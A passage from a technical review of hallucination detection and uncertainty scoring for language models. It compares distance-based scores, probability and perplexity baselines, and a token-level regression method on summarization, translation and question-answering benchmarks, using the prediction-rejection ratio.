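Contribution methods carry over more easily. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins, 2024) applied ALTI to the language model Llama 2 and to Tower, a version trained further on translation data. Each prompt contained five example translations before the source. In one case, Tower copied the translation from the first example word for word, and the real source contributed only about 25% as much as the source side of that example. Such copying doesn't occur in a conventional translator because it is given no examples.

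Setting a cut-off would be difficult, however, because a normal source contribution depends on the model and the prompt. Earlier examples generally contributed more than later ones, and in models without training on parallel text, the first of the five examples contributed the most in over 95% of cases. Training on parallel text reduced the influence of the examples. The method also uses so much memory on a model with seven billion weights that Zaranis and colleagues had to drop the longer inputs.

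Work from 2025 and 2026 keeps parts of this idea but does not use the source mass. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) uses the attention from each generated token to the token just before it, and its examples include French-English mistranslations by Llama 3.1. *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) samples several answers and uses the average Wasserstein distance between their token embeddings. This measures how much the answers vary, so a model that gives the same answer every time would get a low score even if that answer is detached from the source.

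For translation, researchers often use external tools. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) uses BLASER 2.0-QE to find hallucinated translations, which serve as negative examples in training. The hallucination score is 1 − (BLASER score / 5).

Vasileva and Sim chose word alignment because the attention weights of an encoder-decoder translator aren't available when they evaluate outputs. Their alignment check found 17 of the 22 small additions in their English-Italian test set, while their quality-estimation model found four. But the alignment check also flagged 59 translations that annotators had not marked, partly because one English word can need several Italian ones. In one, "get" became "avranno a disposizione" ("will have at their disposal"), and the check treated the extra words as invented.

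## Distance scores in decoder-only large language models

A decoder-only model such as Llama summarizes, translates and answers questions with the same weights, and it receives each request as a single sequence of tokens. Ren and colleagues tested their scores on an encoder-decoder summarizer and translator, and expected the method to work on decoder-only models too. In later tests on decoder-only models, the original scores ranked outputs by quality little better than chance. A modified version works well on some summaries but, unlike the original, needs quality labels for training.

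### What changes without an encoder

In a decoder-only model, one can still compute the output embedding by averaging the last-layer vectors of the generated tokens. The input embedding is harder to define because the prompt contains the instruction, sometimes several worked examples, and the text to be summarized or translated, and a plain average mixes them all.

The effect of including an instruction in the average depends on the length of the text. XSum articles average 544 tokens under the tokenizer of Mistral 7B, an open model, while the French sources in WMT14, a translation test set, average 49. A 20-token instruction would make up under 4% of the averaged tokens for an article of average length but 29% for a French source. If the instruction comes first and stays the same, its vectors also stay the same, because the mask keeps later tokens from influencing earlier ones. The instruction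 then pulls every text's average toward the same point. Rewording it changes the average even if the text is the same.

The reference data are a bigger problem. The BBC summarizer had a clear training set to fit a Gaussian to. Vazhentsev and colleagues point out in their 2025 token-level study that a general-purpose model's pre-training data are extremely large and usually not public, and that the model may also do badly on parts of them. Even with access to the data, RMD would be close to zero for most texts, because pre-training data are largely web text and their Gaussian would nearly coincide with the web background that RMD subtracts.

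Researchers therefore fit the Gaussian to a sample from the task, such as 1,000 XSum articles. The distance then measures how unusual a text is for that task rather than how far it is from what the model learned.

### The prediction-rejection ratio

The newer studies grade scores by the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which compares a score's quality-abstention curve with the best and the most careless ways of abstaining:

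$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

Each AUC is the area under a curve showing the average quality of the remaining outputs as more are removed. The oracle removes outputs in order of their true quality, worst first. A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, 0 matches random removal, and a negative value means that the score tends to remove better outputs first.

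The five summaries A to E from the rank-sum example have an average rating of 0.56, so random removal gives a flat line at 0.56. Removing them by RMD, highest first, leaves averages of 0.56, 0.65, 0.67, 0.80 and 0.80, with a mean of 0.695. The oracle's mean is 0.709, so the PRR of RMD is (0.695 − 0.56)/(0.709 − 0.56), or 0.91. Removing them by perplexity drops two good summaries early and gives a PRR of −0.14.

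This supplies the floor and ceiling that were missing from the areas Ren and colleagues reported. The ratio still depends on the quality metric, and it becomes unreliable when nearly all outputs are equally bad, because the oracle then offers little improvement.

### Sequence-level scores on the LM-Polygraph benchmark

Vashurin and colleagues tested the distance scores on two open base models, Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B v0.2. The models summarized XSum articles and translated from French (WMT14) and German (WMT19) into English, with no examples in the prompt. For each dataset, the team fitted the Gaussians on 1,000 training texts and evaluated the scores on up to 2,000 others. The distances used the last-layer vectors averaged over the generated tokens, so they correspond to Ren's output scores. The researchers measured summary quality with ROUGE-L and AlignScore, which here compares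 the output with the reference text, and translation quality mainly with COMET.

The table gives the PRR of the three distance scores, the two probability scores, and SAR, one of the strongest methods in the benchmark. SAR samples several outputs and weights their probabilities by how relevant each token is and how well the samples agree.

| Model | Score | XSum, ROUGE-L | XSum, AlignScore | French-English, COMET | German-English, COMET |
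|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable LM | MD | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| | RMD | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| | Robust density estimation | −0.13 | −0.59 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| | Output probability | −0.24 | −0.09 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| | Perplexity | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| | SAR | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Mistral | MD | 0.03 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| | RMD | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| | Robust density estimation | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.16 |
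| | Output probability | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| | Perplexity | −0.19 | −0.15 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| | SAR | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

On translation, no distance score exceeds 0.08 when quality is measured with COMET, while probability and perplexity reach between 0.31 and 0.50. The gap is narrower with AlignScore, mostly because probability and perplexity drop to between 0.06 and 0.14, while the distance scores range from −0.06 to 0.10.

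The XSum columns deserve less weight because hardly any of the summaries were good enough for a filter to keep. Their average AlignScore was 0.03 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral. The results also depend heavily on the quality metric. On Stable LM, a score based on mutual information between the article and the summary reached 0.61 with ROUGE-L but 0.04 with AlignScore, and Vashurin and colleagues suspect that ROUGE-L is at fault.

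The hybrid method HUQ, which combined MD with probability, got the same PRR as perplexity to two decimal places for Mistral on both translation sets and by both metrics. The tuning probably gave distance almost no weight.

Output length doesn't explain the failure either. When Vashurin and colleagues pooled all their tasks and grouped the outputs by length, RMD stayed between −0.14 and 0.14 in every group, including answers of one or two characters, where averaging over tokens loses almost nothing. Perplexity scored 0.71 on those short answers and 0.26 on the longest outputs. The distance scores did reasonably well only on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, with PRRs of 0.29 to 0.39. On that task, Mistral's RMD (0.39) beat its perplexity (0.31).

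### Why the scores fell so far

The decoder-only architecture may not be the main cause of these weak results, because this benchmark always draws its reference and test texts from the same dataset, leaving no unfamiliar input to detect. Ren's output RMD was also nearly useless on XSum alone, and its value for summaries came from chats, forum stories and the pooled data. A fairer test of Ren's expectation would score a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar texts against one reference set, which neither Vashurin's benchmark nor the 2025 study does.

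The fit also had too little data. Mistral's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so a covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 texts has no inverse, and Vashurin and colleagues don't explain how they handled this. Robust density estimation avoids the problem because it uses only a few components, but it did worst of the three on average, so more data alone probably wouldn't have fixed the other two.

### Scoring each token against good answers

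The 2025 study also started from the view that averaging the vectors before measuring the distance doesn't work, and it changed both the averaging and the reference set. Its method has five steps.

1. The model answers a set of training prompts, and the method keeps only the good answers. For summaries this means an AlignScore above 0.3.
2. For each layer, it fits a Gaussian to the vectors of all the tokens in the kept answers.
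3. For a new answer, it computes the MD of every token at every layer and averages over the tokens, giving one number per layer. The relative version subtracts the distance to a Gaussian fitted to the tokens that the model generates from background prompts.
4. Distances at neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, so principal component analysis reduces them to ten numbers.
5. A linear regression predicts quality from those ten numbers, optionally with the probability of the whole output as an eleventh.

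The order of operations in step 3 makes a real difference. Take a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in one dimension and an answer with two tokens at 3 and −3. The tokens' average is 0, so the sequence-level MD is 0. The token-level MD is 9 for each token and 9 on average. In general, for any fixed Gaussian and an answer with token vectors $t_1 \dots t_N$ and average $\bar t$,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{MD}(t_i) = \text{MD}(\bar t) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(t_i-\bar t)^T\Sigma^{-1}(t_i-\bar t)$$

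The token-level score is the distance of the average embedding plus a term for how widely the tokens scatter around it. The scatter term addresses the objection in *AP-OOD* that strange tokens can cancel out. But the score still dilutes local errors. If one invented name in a 21-token summary has twice the usual MD, the score rises by only about 5%.

Using tokens also gives far more vectors. If 500 answers pass the quality filter and each has 30 tokens, the fit has 15,000 vectors instead of 500. Tokens from the same answer resemble each other, so they provide less information than 15,000 independent vectors would, but the matrix may at least be invertible.

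The regression can't be trained on the same answers used to fit the Gaussians, because those answers lie closer to the Gaussians than new ones do. Vazhentsev and colleagues fit the Gaussians on one part of the training prompts, train the regression on the other, and then refit the Gaussians on all the training prompts.

### Averages without a regression

They first tested the token averages without learned weights on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Sequence-level MD, RMD and robust density estimation again came out near or below zero on most datasets, and taking the vectors from inner layers didn't help. Token-level MD did consistently better than sequence-level MD, except on the SAMSum chats, where all the versions performed alike. It usually worked best with vectors from the middle layers, although Ren's scores use the last layer.

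Filtering the reference answers raised the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on two question-answering sets. The attention detector Wass-to-Data gained very little from a similar filter because its translator rarely hallucinated. A general-purpose model that answers medical questions or summarizes without task-specific training may get a large share of its answers wrong, and without filtering, those answers would shape the Gaussian.

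### With the regression

The next table compares the PRR of the full method with that of the best of twelve baselines in each setting. "Regression" is the relative version with output probability as the extra feature, and HUQ combines the distance regression with output probability by ranks. Choosing the best baseline after seeing the results somewhat overstates its performance.

| Dataset and metric | Llama: regression | Llama: HUQ | Llama: best rival | Gemma: regression | Gemma: HUQ | Gemma: best rival |
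|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, ROUGE-L | 0.372 | 0.395 | 0.144 (SAPLMA) | 0.407 | 0.441 | 0.221 (SAPLMA) |
| XSum, AlignScore | 0.179 | 0.187 | 0.129 (SAPLMA) | 0.273 | 0.253 | 0.194 (SAPLMA) |
| SAMSum, ROUGE-L | 0.383 | 0.486 | 0.452 (probability) | 0.328 | 0.397 | 0.381 (probability) |
| SAMSum, AlignScore | 0.408 | 0.297 | 0.313 (SAPLMA) | 0.362 | 0.317 | 0.375 (SAPLMA) |
| CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L | 0.135 | 0.126 | 0.150 (perplexity) | −0.048 | 0.034 | 0.085 (lexical similarity) |
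| CNN/DailyMail, AlignScore | 0.016 | 0.048 | 0.242 (perplexity) | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.128 (semantic entropy) |

SAPLMA is a small neural network trained on the vectors of a middle layer to predict whether an answer is true. Lexical similarity measures how much the wording of several sampled outputs overlaps. Semantic entropy measures how evenly sampled outputs are spread across groups with the same meaning.

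The method does well on XSum for both models. Output probability does worse there than on the other two summarization sets, at about −0.34 by ROUGE-L for both models, which left a lot of room for improvement. On SAMSum, the method's advantage over output probability or SAPLMA is small and depends on the metric, and SAPLMA has the best AlignScore result for Gemma. On CNN/DailyMail, the method fails by AlignScore for both models. Vazhentsev and colleagues report this failure without explaining it, but they found that two components worked slightly better than ten on this dataset, which suggests that the layer distances hold little usable information about it.

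Subtracting the background distance changes the formula only slightly but can change the results a lot. Without the extra probability feature, switching from plain to relative distances raised the PRR on XSum from 0.189 to 0.389 for Llama and from −0.071 to 0.444 for Gemma, with quality measured by ROUGE-L. On SAMSum, it lowered the PRR from 0.369 to 0.338 for Llama and from 0.298 to 0.193 for Gemma. Subtraction helps when the directions it cancels are noise, but SAMSum's chats may differ from the background text in directions that carry information about quality.

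The method added 5% to 8% to the generation time, while methods that sample several outputs added 315% to 700%. It also needs fairly few labelled examples. The main experiments used 2,000 training texts per summarization set, but 200 to 500 gave only slightly worse results on most of the datasets, with SAMSum among the exceptions.

Three of the eleven datasets contain summaries and the other eight contain questions. None covers translation, so the near-zero results on the LM-Polygraph benchmark remain the relevant ones for translation by decoder-only models, and those results cover only the sequence-level scores. Vazhentsev and colleagues also didn't test any model with more than 9 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

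### How much of this is still distance from the training data

Ren's score needed only the model's training data and no labels. In the token-level method, the reference set is the model's own good answers to the same kind of prompt, so a large distance means that an answer is unlike the good ones.

The regression can also predict that an answer is better because it is further from the good ones, since its weights can be negative. Suppose it scores an answer as twice the distance at layer 15 minus the distance at layer 30, with a high total predicting a bad answer. An answer with a distance of 1 at both layers gets a total of 1. If its distance at layer 30 rises to 3, the total falls to −1, which predicts a better answer.

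The finished score is a trained quality-estimation model that takes distances as its features. Like COMET and its relatives, it needs scored examples, which is their main weakness. Unlike COMET, it has to be refitted for every generator, but it can use signals from inside the generator. The distances seem to help as features. On XSum with Llama, SAPLMA, which also learns from internal vectors and quality labels, got less than half this score's PRR when quality was measured by ROUGE-L. But the two methods also differ in the number of layers and the type of model they use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

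### Leaving one dataset out

If the method has become a trained estimator, it should do worse on text unlike its training examples. The 2025 study tested this by training on 400 examples from each dataset except the one used for testing, with AlignScore as the target. SAMSum was the only one of the three summarization sets used for testing. As noted in the discussion of HUQ, both combinations did worse than output probability on SAMSum when scored by ROUGE-L, but better when scored by AlignScore. The training data still included XSum and CNN/DailyMail, so SAMSum was a new kind of text but not a new task.

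The method transferred unevenly across the question-answering sets. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the regression with probability fell from 0.353 to 0.122, below the 0.277 of probability alone, while HUQ fell only from 0.308 to 0.283. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, HUQ improved from 0.609 to 0.770. Vazhentsev and colleagues take that as a sign of broad generalization, but it is odd for a method to do better without examples of the task, and the thresholds it learned with them may have been poor.

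HUQ had the best average rank of the eight methods over the five test sets, at 1.71, followed by output probability at 2.29 and the regression at 3.00. SAPLMA and another supervised detector, Factoscope, tied for last. HUQ is the safer choice for unfamiliar text because it can fall back on probability, while the regression applies fixed weights to distances that no longer mean the same thing. But HUQ's margin over output probability, which needs no training, is small.

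### Work from 2026

Distance scores are still used as uncertainty estimators for large language models. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) includes MD, RMD, robust density estimation and the hybrids, all with a reference fitted on a held-out part of the training data. Its MD uses a vector computed from the prompt and the answer together. This suits decoder-only models because they process both as one sequence, and in principle a joint vector can reflect a mismatch between the answer and its prompt.

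*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) extends the use of quality labels by measuring two distances for each generated token, one to tokens from correct answers and one to tokens from incorrect answers. It computes these distances from features taken across the model's layers. A trained calibrator combines both distances with the model's own confidence in the token, and a perplexity formula turns the adjusted confidences into one score for the answer. If a token lies 2 units from the correct group and 5 from the incorrect one, the distances count as evidence that the answer is correct.

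Subtracting one of these distances from the other would give something close to RMD, with wrong answers as the background. Ren's output score was a rougher version of this, since its background probably included many defective outputs. The 2026 paper tested how well the distances separate right from wrong answers to short factual questions, using a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Summaries would be harder to label as right or wrong, since a summary might have one invented name among 20 correct words.
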